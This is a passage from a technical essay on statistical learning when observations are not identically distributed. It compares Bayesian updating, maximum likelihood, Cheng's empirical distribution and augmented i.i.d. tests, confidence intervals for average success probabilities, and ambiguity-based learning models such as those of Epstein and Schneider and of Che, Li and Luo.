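Bayes' rule and small partial updates accumulate evidence differently. When the learner is almost certain of 3/4, heads multiplies the probability it gives to 1/4 by about 1/3, and tails multiplies it by about 3. Bayes' rule adds up the logarithms of these factors, which average −0.366, so the probability of 1/4 goes to zero. Small partial updates add up the factors minus 1. The average factor is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.22, which is above 1, so the probability of 1/4 rises again whenever it gets too low. It stops changing on average at 1/6, where the mixture gives heads the coin's true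 probability of 2/3.

Bervoets and colleagues use the same contrast to compare their rule with a learning rate. An exponent η multiplies every logarithm by η, so the average stays negative. If the set of candidates is finite and one is closest, a learner with a fixed positive learning rate therefore ends up at the same candidate as a Bayesian. The learning rate can still be useful in the regression experiments, where the aim was to reach the best single candidate and standard updating failed to do so.

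Sometimes the learner wants something other than the best mixture. Bervoets and colleagues describe a learner who must identify which of two states is true from repeated signals. The signal is high with probability 2/3 in the true state, but she believes this probability is 1/10 in that state and 9/10 in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the slower learner settles on a probability of 7/24 for the right one. If her beliefs about the two states were swapped, the Bayesian would become certain of the right state and the slower learner would settle on 17/24. In both cases the slower learner has a warning that neither candidate is true, because otherwise her belief would not settle between them.

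The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates, a finite set of outcomes, and identically distributed data. If the slower learner has candidates 0.2 and 0.8 and the viewers alternate between those two probabilities, her prediction approaches 0.5, which again matches the average but no single viewer's probability. In the doubling blocks, with weights of 1/n, her prediction swings between about 0.46 and 0.54 forever. These swings are smaller than those of the running average, but she never learns that the next viewer's probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, even though those are her only candidates.

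## Methods that keep the true process, and what they recover

Fitting one common probability to viewers who differ recovers at most the average of their marginal probabilities. If their distributions are unrelated, independent observations reveal little else. But this average is enough for methods that keep the true process, because in a large sample the true process must match the observed frequencies, however flexible the alternative processes are.

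### What one observation per distribution reveals

The observed frequencies track the average marginal, but Cheng gives two reasons in the 2022 paper why this does not identify the process. One is that each marginal produces only one observation. If a separate fair coin flip sets each viewer's probability to 0.2 or 1.0, every record is as probable as it would be under random sampling with probability 0.6 for every viewer. A test that rejects "0.6 for everyone" 5 percent of the time when it is true will therefore also reject it only 5 percent of the time when viewers differ, averaged over the coin flips.

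The other reason is that two processes can have the same marginals for every viewer so far and different marginals for all later viewers, so even knowing the past marginals exactly would not determine the future ones.

*Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) studies how many observations it takes to learn about the average of many sources' distributions. Each source, such as a person, a time period or a patch of soil, has its own distribution over the same k outcomes, and the learner gets a fixed number of independent draws from each. With one draw per source, learning the average distribution to within ε takes a number of draws proportional to k/ε², just as if all sources were identical. The error is measured in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

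Unequal sources don't make the average distribution harder to estimate, because the observed frequency of an outcome with average probability p has a variance of at most p/T after T draws, whatever the individual probabilities are. Summing the typical errors over all k outcomes gives an expected total variation distance of at most half the square root of k/T between the observed frequencies and the average distribution. If 22,500 viewers each name a favourite among 100 genres, the observed frequencies are within 0.1 of the average distribution with probability at least 2/3.

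Learning the whole average distribution takes many draws when there are many outcomes, but some questions take far fewer if the sources are identical. To test whether a distribution is uniform, a learner can count repeats, since a uniform distribution produces fewer on average than any other distribution on the same outcomes. This takes a number of draws proportional to √k/ε², where k is the number of outcomes and ε is the smallest departure from uniformity the learner wants to detect.

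This shortcut fails when each of many different sources supplies only one draw. Suppose there are 1,000 films and 500 viewers. In the first scenario, each viewer always picks one particular film, and no two viewers pick the same one. In the second, each viewer picks at random between two films, and no two viewers have a film in common. Either way, the learner sees 500 different films, each picked once. But the average distribution is uniform over all 1,000 films in the second scenario, while half the films are never picked in the first. A learner who does not know in advance which films each viewer might pick cannot tell the scenarios apart. Garg and colleagues prove that with k/2 single draws or fewer, no test can reliably distinguish a uniform average from one at a distance of 1/4 or more from uniform.

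A second draw from each viewer solves the problem. All 500 viewers repeat their first choice in the first scenario, and only about 250 do in the second. The test by Garg and colleagues adds the number of repeats to twice the number of matches between two viewers' first choices, then divides by the squared number of viewers. The expected result is the sum of the squared probabilities of the average distribution. It is 500/250,000 = 0.002 in the first scenario and 250/250,000 = 0.001 in the second, which is the lowest possible value for a distribution over 1,000 films.

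With two draws per source, a number of sources proportional to √k/ε² + 1/ε⁴ is enough, where k is the number of outcomes. This matches the best possible rate for identical sources when ε is at least k^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 outcomes. The proof has constants as large as 2,600, so it guarantees that the method needs less data than learning the whole distribution only when k is very large.

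The learner must also record which draws came from the same source. A repeat by one viewer and a match between two viewers are different kinds of evidence, and pooling the draws makes them impossible to tell apart. Garg and colleagues prove that with two draws per source, no test that uses only the pooled draws can succeed, even if the number of sources is a certain fixed fraction of k. To compare the averages of two groups of sources, they use three draws from each source and a number of sources proportional to k^(2/3)/ε^(8/3), though they believe two draws would be enough.

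The obstacle also disappears if the number of draws from each source follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Some sources then provide two or more draws by chance. The pooled draws have the same distribution as a Poisson number of draws from the average of the sources' distributions, so every test designed for identical sources works.

For likes and dislikes, k is only 2, so learning the average takes few responses and needs no shortcut. A second response from each viewer would instead help show how much the viewers differ. As with the coins from the bag, two likes from the same viewer are more common if half the viewers have probability 0.2 and half have 1.0 (52 percent) than if all have 0.6 (36 percent).

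### The empirical distribution method

Cheng's empirical distribution method, which the 2022 paper calls average-then-update, uses only the average of the probabilities a process gives to each outcome. The learner chooses a tolerance ε above zero in advance. After N observations, she compares the observed frequency of each outcome with the average of the N probabilities the process gives to it. She keeps the process if the largest gap is smaller than ε.

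Whichever process in the possible set is true, and however small the tolerance ε > 0, with probability one there is a time after which she always keeps the truth. Cheng's proof applies Kolmogorov's law to each outcome separately. Let σ_i² be the variance of the variable that is 1 if observation i has the outcome and 0 otherwise. By this law, the gap between the outcome's frequency and its average probability converges to zero with probability one if the sum of σ_i²/i² is finite. Since a variable that is 0 or 1 has variance at most 1/4, the sum is at most π²/24, or about 0.41, for every independent process. Each outcome therefore has a time after which its gap stays below ε, and because there are finitely many outcomes, all the gaps stay below ε after the latest of these times.

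Unlike maximum likelihood, the method compares each process only with the data, not with the other processes. Adding rivals can therefore enlarge the retained set but cannot remove the true process from it. Cheng points out that the method works wherever a strong law of large numbers holds, including for some dependent processes, such as certain Markov chains.

In the film example, the truth has an average marginal of 1/3, and every rival's is at least 3/5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner keeps the truth if the like rate is between 0.233 and 0.433, and she keeps some of the rivals if it is above 0.5. With 300 viewers, she discards the truth about 3 times in 10,000, whereas maximum likelihood discards it 71 percent of the time.

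With 30 viewers and the same tolerance, she rejects the true process one time in three. In most of these cases she keeps no process, because the like rate is below 0.233 or between 0.433 and 0.5. If her possible set contains the true process, an empty result must be wrong, so she would at least learn that her tolerance was too small for the sample.

The method also gives the right answer in the two-class example, where a Bayesian who assumed independent coin flips became certain of the wrong class. With a tolerance below 0.1, the learner eventually drops the whole lower class, because that class's averages never exceed 0.5 while the like rate approaches 0.6. In the doubling-blocks example, the average marginal never converges, but the observed frequency tracks it, so the true process stays in the retained set.

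The method recovers less about individual viewers. Suppose that odd-numbered viewers like the film with probability 3/5 and even-numbered viewers with probability 1, so the like rate approaches 0.8. The learner drops the hypothesis of 1/3 and keeps all patterns in which about half of the past viewers have probability 1, no matter which half. She even keeps the reversed pattern, which gives probability 1 to the odd-numbered viewers, although about 40 percent of them disliked the film. She could safely remove patterns that make the record impossible, since the true pattern is never one of them. But this would not improve her prediction for the next viewer, because the remaining patterns still allow a probability of 3/5 or 1.

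### The augmented i.i.d. test

A fixed tolerance is too strict for small samples and too loose for large ones. The usual solution is to set the tolerance so that the learner keeps the true process with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The learner could do this by testing every process separately, but with 300 viewers the film example has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, each with its own variance, and each new viewer doubles the number of patterns.

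Cheng's augmented i.i.d. test avoids this with two steps:

1. Construct an ordinary confidence region for a common distribution, as if all observations were identically distributed.
2. Keep each process in the possible set whose average marginal lies in that region.

For yes-or-no data, Cheng's first step uses the 95 percent Wilson interval, which contains every common probability p within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N) of the observed frequency. The second step brings back the heterogeneous processes that the first step left out. With 100 likes among 300 viewers, the interval runs from 0.282 to 0.388, so the learner keeps the truth and drops all the rivals. With 10 likes among 30 viewers, it runs from 0.192 to 0.512, which still excludes the rivals.

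It may seem risky to use an interval that assumes identical observations when they may differ. The interval remains valid because differences between the observations can only reduce the variance of their average. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a survey of sums of independent yes-or-no variables, gives the exact formula. If p̄ is the average probability among n observations, the variance of the number of successes is

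n·p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)².

The first term is what the variance would be if all observations shared the probability p̄. The second is the sum of the squared differences between the individual probabilities and p̄, and it is zero only if the probabilities are all equal.

Suppose again that half the viewers have probability 0.2 and half have 1.0. The average is 0.6, so a common probability would give a variance of 0.24 per viewer. Each viewer's probability differs from 0.6 by 0.4, and subtracting the square of that difference, 0.16, leaves an average variance of 0.08. A direct calculation gives the same result, because viewers with probability 0.2 have a variance of 0.16 and viewers with probability 1.0 have none. With 300 viewers, the standard error of the like rate is 0.016 instead of 0.028. A 95 percent interval that assumes a common probability therefore misses the average about 0.07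 percent of the time, instead of about 5 percent.

Cheng extends the formula to more than two outcomes, whose variances and covariances form a matrix. Subtracting the true process's matrix from the one for a common distribution with the same average leaves the covariance matrix of the marginals across observations. A covariance matrix cannot give any combination of outcomes a negative variance, so the region for the common distribution contains the region that the learner would have built if she had known every marginal. The test therefore keeps the truth with a limiting probability of at least the chosen level. The theorem assumes that every process gives every outcome a positive probability and that the possible set is compact, which together keep these probabilities bounded away from zero.

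The region can be difficult to compute when there are many outcomes. As an alternative, Cheng constructs a separate interval for each outcome at a stricter confidence level and combines the intervals. This also keeps the true process often enough, but it usually keeps more false ones.

The augmented test keeps more false processes than necessary. Suppose a process gives the first 150 viewers probability 0.2 and the next 150 probability 1.0, and the like rate among all 300 is 0.65. A test that used this process's own standard error would reject it, because the gap between the observed and expected rates is about 3.1 standard errors. The augmented test uses the larger standard error, which makes the gap about 1.8, so it keeps the process. In the 2022 paper, Cheng accepts this in exchange for a simple method, since the data could not have singled out the true process anyway. That is a good reason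 when the learner cares about future observations that the past ones barely constrain. It is weaker when she wants to estimate something that all the observations share, because a sharper test could then give her a narrower answer.

### Exact intervals for small samples

Cheng's guarantee relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor if the sample is small or the outcome is rare. Exact results exist for yes-or-no data. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, among all sums of independent yes-or-no variables with the same expected total, the binomial, in which all the probabilities are equal, is the most spread out.

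Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, use this kind of result to examine the Clopper–Pearson interval. The two-sided 95 percent interval contains every common probability that gives more than a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and more than a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as low. They prove that the interval remains valid for the average of unequal probabilities at any confidence level of 50 percent or more. A learner with yes-or-no data can therefore use it in the first step of the augmented test, with a guarantee that holds for every sample size.

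The one-sided version, which gives only a lower or only an upper bound, is not quite valid. Suppose that 99 of 100 viewers are certain to dislike a film and the last one likes it with probability 0.0513, so the average probability is 0.000513. The chance of at least one like is 5.13 percent, whereas it would be 5.00 percent if every viewer had the average probability. A single like raises the 95 percent lower bound to the true average. Because the interval excludes its endpoint, it then misses the true average, and this happens slightly more than 5 percent of the time. Hoeffding's comparison of tail probabilities does not rule this out, because it applies only to counts at least one away from the expected total, and one like is less than one away from the expected total of 0.05.

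The error is tiny and easy to correct. Mattner and Tasto show that, for confidence levels of 75 percent or more and at least two observations, only the bound for a single success has to change. In this example, it drops from 0.000513 to 0.05/100 = 0.0005. They also list several papers that wrongly treated the one-sided interval as valid, and trace the mistake to an unclear remark by Hoeffding.

Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability of independent Bernoulli trials*, give formulas for every confidence level. They prove that their lower bound is the highest possible at every count among valid lower bounds that never fall as the number of successes rises. They compare it with a cruder bound from Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. Subtracting √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the observed frequency gives that lower bound with confidence 1 −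 α, and adding the same amount gives an upper bound. With 100 likes among 300 viewers, the average like probability is at most 0.404 by Hoeffding's inequality and at most 0.381 by the exact method, each with 95 percent confidence. Both bounds are far below the rivals' minimum of 0.6.

### A coin model with limited variation

In the film example the retained set is easy to describe, because the two hypotheses are far apart. Cheng also works through a model, adapted from one by Peter Walley, in which the learner has to estimate a number that all observations share. The probability of heads on flip i is

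(1 − δ)θ + δψ_i.

θ is the same for every flip, while ψ_i can be any number between 0 and 1 for each flip. The learner knows δ, which determines how much the flips can differ. For example, if δ = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, each flip can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

Suppose the true θ is 0.5 and every ψ_i so far has been 1. Each flip then had a 0.6 probability of heads, so the head rate in a long sequence approaches 0.6. The empirical distribution method keeps a value of θ if some choice of the ψ_i gives an average marginal of 0.6. This requires 0.8θ to be at most 0.6 and 0.8θ + 0.2 to be at least 0.6, so θ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The next flip's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 if θ is 0.5, and between 0.6 and 0.8 if θ is 0.75. The full prediction is therefore 0.4 to 0.8, which is the head rate plus or minus δ.

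Maximum likelihood gives a more precise estimate, but it is wrong. The likelihood is highest when ψ_i is 1 for every head and 0 for every tail, so a head has likelihood 0.8θ + 0.2 and a tail has likelihood 1 − 0.8θ. With 60 percent heads, the product is highest when 0.8θ = 0.52, so the estimate of θ is 0.65 and the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is between 0.52 and 0.72. If the next flip has ψ = 0, its true probability of heads is 0.4, far below this range. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, the highest likelihood for any process with θ = 0.65 is about 6 × 10⁸ times the highest for any process with θ = 0.5, the correct value.

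That best-fitting process does not match the observed head rate of 0.60. It gives heads probability 0.72 on the 60 percent of flips that came up heads and 0.52 on the rest, so its average marginal probability of heads is 0.64. With a tolerance below 0.04, the empirical distribution method would drop this process but keep others with θ = 0.65.

With a finite sample, the learner replaces the head rate with its Wilson interval. For 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the 95 percent interval is 0.569 to 0.630. To get the smallest θ she keeps, she subtracts 0.2 from the lower end and divides by 0.8. To get the largest, she divides the upper end by 0.8. For the prediction, she subtracts 0.2 from the lower end and adds 0.2 to the upper end.

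| Method, at a head rate of 0.6 | Values of θ kept | Probability of heads on the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| Empirical distribution method, tolerance near zero | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Augmented test, 1,000 flips | 0.462 to 0.787 | 0.369 to 0.830 |
| Augmented test, 100,000 flips | 0.496 to 0.754 | 0.397 to 0.803 |

A hundred times more data would shorten the prediction interval only from 0.46 to 0.41, and at this head rate it will never be shorter than 0.4. Cheng's theorem does not strictly cover this model, because the model allows flips with probability 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem, and each of its endpoints is within 0.001 of the Wilson interval's.

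### Why the range for θ stays wide

A better method could not narrow the range for θ in this example. Each flip has probability 0.6 of heads if θ is 0.5 and every ψ_i is 1, or if θ is 0.75 and every ψ_i is 0. The two processes give every possible record the same probability, so the data cannot favour either one. The same is true for every value of θ in between, with a suitable choice of ψ_i. Econometricians call θ partially identified, because even unlimited data would narrow it only to a set of values.

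The width of that set depends on δ, which the learner has to choose. With δ = 0, all flips have the same probability and she learns it exactly. With δ = 1, the next flip can have any probability regardless of the past flips, so the data don't help her predict it. She cannot estimate δ from single flips, since a constant probability of 0.6 is compatible with every value from 0 to 1. If she sets δ too low, the true process may not be in her possible set, and the guarantees no longer apply.

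### Order and known structure

In other cases the methods lose information because matching the average ignores the order of the observations. Suppose the head rate in a long sequence was 0.7 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. The overall rate is 0.6, so the empirical distribution method again keeps every θ from 0.5 to 0.75. But the first half requires θ to be at least 0.625, and the second half requires it to be at most 0.625. Applying the method to each half separately therefore identifies θ as exactly 0.625 and narrows the predicted chance of heads on the next flip to between 0.5 and 0.7.

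With a finite sample, the learner must account for testing twice. If each half has 500 flips and she uses a 97.5 percent interval for each, both intervals are correct with a probability of about 95 percent or more. She then keeps values of θ between 0.565 and 0.687 and predicts 0.452 to 0.750 for the next flip. Testing the pooled 1,000 flips instead gives a wider range for that prediction, 0.369 to 0.830.

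She has to fix the split before she sees the results. If she put all the heads in one group and all the tails in the other, the first group would require θ = 1 and the second θ = 0, and she would reject every process. Choosing groups to fit the outcomes is the same kind of overfitting that makes maximum likelihood go wrong in the film example.

Cheng suggests a similar split when the learner knows that odd-numbered and even-numbered observations have different characteristics, and notes that such refinements must be tailored to each case. The gain depends on what she knows about each group. If she knows that all odd-numbered viewers share one like probability and all even-numbered viewers another, she can learn both, as when she could see each viewer's kind in the doubling blocks. If she knows only that the groups differ, she learns the average like probability of each group's past viewers,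 but no more than before about the next viewer's probability.

Repeated observations also provide structure, as in the tests by Garg and colleagues. Suppose the learner can flip each coin in Cheng's model twice with the same ψ_i, and half the coins have probability 0.5 while the other half have 0.7. The average is 0.6, but both flips are heads for 37 percent of the coins, compared with 36 percent if every coin had 0.6. The extra percentage point is the variance of the probabilities, 0.01. All the probabilities must lie within a range of width 0.2, and the variance can reach 0.01 only if half of them are at each end. Since the average is 0.6, the range must be 0.5 to 0.7, so θ must be 0.625. Measuring such a small difference would take a few thousand pairs of flips, and a new coin could still have any probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

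## Information sources of unknown precision

In Cheng's coin model, each flip depends on a number that all flips share and on a feature of its own. Information often has this structure, as when several thermometers of different quality measure the same temperature. Epstein and Schneider built a theory of learning on this division and motivate it with bets on urns.

### Bets on three kinds of urn

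Each urn holds five balls, black or white, and a hidden toss of a fair coin decides the colour of one of them, the coin ball. In the first scenario, the other four are two black and two white, and the bettor sees repeated draws, with replacement, from a single urn. The second scenario also uses a single urn, but she knows only that the other four include at least one ball of each colour. The third uses the series of urns from the discussion of likelihood rules, where the coin ball has the same colour in every urn and a new administrator chooses the other four before each draw.

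Before the first draw, black has probability 1/2 in the first scenario and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 in the other two. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether on black or on white. No single probability can explain both choices, because if black had less than an even chance in the second urn, white would have more. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. A bettor who dislikes ambiguity may judge each bet by the lowest probability of winning she considers possible. For black, these lowest probabilities are as follows.

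| Draws seen so far | Known balls, one urn | Unknown balls, one urn | Unknown balls, new urn each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One, black | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.314 |
| Very many, 60 percent black | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After one black draw, the third scenario is slightly worse than the second because the bettor can combine two pessimistic assumptions. She can suppose that the first urn had three black balls besides the coin ball, so that the black draw reveals little about the coin ball, and that the next urn has only one. With a single urn, she must make the same assumption about both draws. After many draws from a single urn, she knows its composition, so no ambiguity remains. In the third scenario, she knows no more about the next administrator's choice than she did about the first one's.

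### Several likelihoods for each parameter

A Bayesian gives each value of the unknown parameter one likelihood, which is a probability distribution for an observation. Epstein and Schneider allow several likelihoods for each value. For example, a draw is black with probability between 2/5 and 4/5 if the coin ball is black, and between 1/5 and 3/5 if the coin ball is white.

In their terms, a theory consists of a prior over the parameter and one likelihood for each past observation. The learner updates every theory by Bayes' rule and drops those that fail the likelihood-ratio test described earlier, with its threshold α. Because she repeats the test on the whole record after each observation, a dropped theory can return. To predict the next observation, she combines the surviving theories' beliefs about the parameter with all the likelihoods, because she learns nothing about the next administrator's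 choice from past ones.

With α = 0 she never drops a theory, and more data can make her less sure. Her probability that the coin ball is black ranges from 0.37 to 0.82 after five draws with three black, from 0.26 to 0.95 after ten with six black, and from about 0.005 to almost exactly 1 after 50 with 30 black. The range widens because opposite assumptions about the other balls lead to more extreme conclusions as the record grows. If all the administrators put in only one black ball, the 30 black draws are strong evidence for a black coin ball, but if they all put in three, the 20 white draws are strong evidence for a white one. With α = 0.001, the range still widens between the fifth and the twentieth draw, but the test later narrows it.

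In the long run, any positive α leads to certainty about the coin ball, provided that the frequency of black converges to something other than 1/2. The ambiguity about the next draw remains. If 60 percent of the draws are black, the learner concludes that the coin ball is black and that the next draw is black with probability 0.4 to 0.8. But as shown earlier, the coin ball may be white, and then the probability that the next draw is black could be as low as 0.2, which is outside her range.

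Epstein and Schneider argue that a Bayesian whose beliefs fail to converge on the truth still expects them to, while their learner knows that there are some factors she will never learn about, and this affects her decisions. But the modeller has to decide in advance which features can be learned, and Epstein and Schneider concede that they have no counterpart of de Finetti's theorem to justify their representation.

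Whether ambiguity lasts depends on whether the surviving models make different predictions. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, show that the ambiguity of a Bayesian with several priors over a set of models fades if the evidence supports only models with identical predictions, even if none of these models is true. This happens with the single urn of unknown composition but cannot happen when each draw comes from a new urn.

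### An interval of conflicting certainties

Now suppose a learner wants to find the true value of a quantity, and each source reports that value plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. Each source has its own variance, and the learner knows only that all the variances lie between 1 and 2.

One cautious approach is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in a set and keeps all the results. If each distribution is a single process, with a definite true value and a definite variance for every source, then the learner would be ignoring her data, as Cheng points out. The reports are independent, so past reports do not change what any one process implies about future ones, and Bayes' rule does not eliminate any of the processes.

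Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, avoid this by giving the learner a prior over the true value. She updates it once for every possible sequence of variances, which produces a set of posteriors. With unlimited data, each posterior concentrates on a single value, and together these values fill an interval.

Five thermometers that report 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees illustrate how the interval arises. Ignoring the prior, the posterior centres on an average of the reports, each weighted by 1 divided by its assumed variance. If the learner assumes a variance of 1 for the two highest reports and 2 for the rest, the two highest count double and the average is 143/7, or 20.43. Assuming a variance of 1 for the two lowest reports and 2 for the rest gives 19.57.

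With many reports, the same reasoning gives the limits exactly. Suppose the true value is 0 and every true variance is 1. To push the weighted average as high as possible, the learner gives double weight to every report above some cut-off. The best cut-off is the resulting average itself, m, because a report pulls the average up only if it lies above it. At m, the average amount by which reports exceed m (counting those below as zero), times 2, must equal the average amount by which they fall short of it. The shortfall is always greater than the excess by m, since the reports average 0. The excess must therefore equal m. For a standard normal distribution this means

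φ(m) − m(1 − Φ(m)) = m,

where φ is the density and Φ the probability of a value below m. The solution is m ≈ 0.276. By symmetry, the lower limit is −0.276.

After 10,000 reports, the posterior at the top of the interval has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so its mean is 23 standard deviations from the truth. The posterior at the bottom is just as narrow and is off by the same amount in the other direction. The limits depend only on the ratio of the highest to the lowest allowed variance. They are 0.04 on either side of the truth when the ratio is 1.1, and 0.90 when it is 10.

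Reshidi and colleagues assume that the learner judges her options by the worst case, and they find that her long-run estimate is generically incorrect. In the symmetric case above, if overestimates and underestimates carry equal penalties, she picks the middle of the interval, which is the truth. If the penalty per unit is three times as large for underestimates, the estimate with the smallest worst-case penalty is three quarters of the way up the interval, at 0.138, and it stays there however many reports arrive. Someone who had learned the true value would choose 0 whatever the penalties. Skewed errors have a similar effect. If they follow an exponential distribution shifted to have mean 0 and variance 1, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.28 and its middle is about 0.02 too high. Reshidi and colleagues also find that even a little ambiguity can cause large errors, although in the simple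 normal case a small range of variances gives a narrow interval.

This learner goes wrong even though no single theory of hers would mislead her. If she fixed any sequence of variances between 1 and 2 before seeing the reports, her weighted average would converge to the truth even if the sequence were completely wrong, because the weights would be unrelated to the errors. The wrong answers come from sequences that match the reports, with low variances exactly where the reports were high, and there is a new sequence of this kind for each sample size. The convergence holds for every fixed sequence but not for all of them at once. Similarly, every fixed rival in the film example eventually loses to the truth, but the best rival at each sample size wins.

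The reports are also evidence against such sequences. After 1,000 reports, the theory that the true value is 0.276, with variance 1 for reports above it and 2 for those below, has a likelihood about 10²⁵ times lower than the truth. Prior-by-prior updating does not use this fact.

### The sample mean and its condition

Cheng's reply is the sample mean method, which adapts the empirical distribution method to this problem. The learner keeps every value within a chosen distance ε of the average of the reports. The average converges to the true value by Kolmogorov's strong law, whatever the variances are. So however small she makes ε, the truth is eventually among the values she keeps. With 10,000 reports and variances of at most 2, the probability that the average misses the truth by more than 0.05 is at most about 0.0004.

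The method doesn't use the lower limit on the variances. The upper limit is stronger than necessary, because the strong law also holds when the variances grow slowly, for example in proportion to the square root of the source's position in the sequence.

Weighting all sources equally makes the estimate only slightly less precise. If half of the N sources have variance 1 and half have variance 2, someone who knew which was which could use the ideal weights and get an estimate with variance 1.33/N. The plain average has variance 1.5/N, which is 12.5 percent higher, the largest percentage increase for any mix of variances between 1 and 2. The learner can therefore ignore the variances, which she could not learn from one report per source anyway, and still find the value.

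The condition is that all sources have the same mean, as Cheng stresses. If each source may also be biased by up to 0.1 in either direction, the average may settle up to 0.1 from the truth, and no amount of data will reveal the error. Epstein and Schneider's example of an investor has this problem. The expected monthly return on stocks is a fixed number plus a disturbance of limited size that changes from month to month in ways she does not try to learn. Her range for the next month's expected return is the average past return, plus or minus the sum of the maximum disturbance and a margin for sampling error. With α = 0.1 and the volatility of American stocks from 1926 to 2004, the margin falls from about 1.07 percentage points a month after ten years to 0.38 after 79 years, but the part due to the disturbance never shrinks.

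The learner has to know that each thermometer is right on average. She cannot check this from the reports, because a bias that all the thermometers share would look exactly like a different temperature.

### Maximum likelihood with free variances

Maximum likelihood fails in the film example, but it works here when the variances are between 1 and 2, even though every report has its own free variance.

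For any candidate value, the variance that maximizes a report's likelihood is the squared distance between the report and the candidate, or the nearest allowed variance if that is outside the allowed range. With this variance, the log-likelihood depends only on the distance and falls as the distance grows. Whatever a source's true variance, its report is more likely to land within a given distance of the true value than within the same distance of any other candidate. The expected log-likelihood of every report is therefore highest at the truth, and the estimate converges to the truth.

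Choosing the variances after seeing the reports still overfits. With 300 reports and true variances all equal to 1, it raises the likelihood by a factor of roughly 10¹² compared with the true process. But the variances can be chosen just as freely for every candidate value, and the gain does not favour values on one side of the truth. In the film example, only the rivals could be adjusted to fit the data. In the changing-urns example, the probabilities can be adjusted for either colour of the coin ball, but their range is centred on 0.6 for black and 0.4 for white, so a frequency above one half favours black even when the ball is white.

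Maximum likelihood assigns the wrong variance to nearly all past reports, but this does no harm here. Future sources can still have any variance from 1 to 2, so the learner's prediction of the next report is as good as her estimate of the true value.

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, proposes keeping a prior over the true value but replacing the likelihood in Bayes' rule with the highest likelihood the signal could have had in each state. The resulting posterior does not depend on the order in which independent signals arrive. With the normal reports, it concentrates on the truth because of the same symmetry. With the changing urns, it can become certain of the wrong colour because it makes the same comparison as maximum likelihood.

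Maximum likelihood breaks down when a variance may be arbitrarily close to zero. The learner can then set the true value equal to any one report and shrink that report's variance, so that its density grows without limit while the other densities stay positive. After 300 reports, the likelihood has 300 infinite peaks, one at each report, typically spread from nearly three standard deviations below the truth to nearly three above it. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no unique estimate, and the true value is almost certainly not at any of the peaks. Neyman and Scott's astronomer, whose plates also had unknown precision, did not have this problem because each plate carried several measurements, which could not all agree exactly with one velocity. The plain average of the reports is unaffected. Setting a positive minimum variance, however small, makes the peaks finite and the estimate converge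 again, though a good estimate from a small sample may require a minimum far above zero.

### Choosing a rule against the worst source

A learner might also want a single rule for forming beliefs that does reasonably well whatever the quality of her source. Che, Li and Luo (2026) derive such a rule in *Learning Against Nature*. In their model, the world is in one of two equally probable states, and the learner sees n signals. Each is correct with the same probability π, which she knows only to be between 1/2 (useless) and 1 (perfect). The signals are therefore identically distributed given the state, and π is the only thing she does not know about the source.

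Her regret is the squared difference between her belief and the belief of someone who knows π. She chooses the rule that minimizes her expected regret under the source that makes it largest. Che and colleagues use regret because a maxmin learner would ignore the data, since the worst source for her is a useless one.

With a single signal, the best rule is to move from a belief of 1/2 to 3/4 in the state the signal indicates. If the source is perfect, the right belief is 1, and if it is useless, the right belief is 1/2, so the regret is 1/16 either way. The opponent's best strategy is to choose between these two sources with equal probability.

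With many signals, a perfect source would be easy to recognise, so the opponent uses a weaker one. In large samples the opponent chooses a useless source with probability 0.524 and otherwise one whose signals are correct with probability 1/2 + 0.799/√n, which is 0.508 for 10,000 signals. Suppose 5,080 of those signals indicate the first state. Someone who knew the source was informative would give that state a probability of 99.4 percent, and someone who knew it was useless would give it 50 percent. The robust rule gives about 81 percent. As the sample grows, the opponent weakens the source just fast enough to offset the extra signals, so regret never falls to zero and the learner never becomes certain. Che and colleagues prove that the 1/√n rate also holds for any finite set of possible signals and for a broad class of regret measures.

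This incomplete learning depends on a source that gets worse as the sample grows, much as Cheng's uniform prior in the film example changed with every viewer. If the source is fixed and even slightly informative, the robust rule eventually leads to the true state, but slowly. The error shrinks like e^(−C√n), where C grows with the quality of the source, while for a learner who knows π it shrinks at least exponentially in n. To cut the error from one in a million to one in a trillion, the robust learner needs about four times as many signals, and the learner who knows π needs about twice as many. In large samples the robust learner always infers too little, because she has to allow for her source being almost useless.

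The timing of the worst case also matters. Che and colleagues fix the source before the signals arrive. They note that if an opponent could choose the source after seeing the signals, worst-case regret would stay constant as the sample grew. Prior-by-prior updating gives an imaginary opponent the same advantage, since the worst sequence of variances fits the reports already seen.

### Lasting disagreement about the same evidence

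Uncertainty about what signals mean can also keep two Bayesians from agreeing, even when they see the same evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that the standard argument for eventual agreement between people with different priors depends on the assumption that they know how probable each signal is in each state.

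The main example has two states, A and B, and two signals, a and b. Given the state, the signals are independent and identically distributed, but Ann and Bob are both uncertain how often the signals are correct. Ann is 99 percent sure that the share of correct signals is between 0.695 and 0.705, and Bob is 99 percent sure that it is between 0.715 and 0.725. Each assigns the remaining 1 percent to a uniform distribution over all possible shares, under which the signals tell them nothing about the state. Ann's prior probability for A is 1/3 and Bob's is 2/3.

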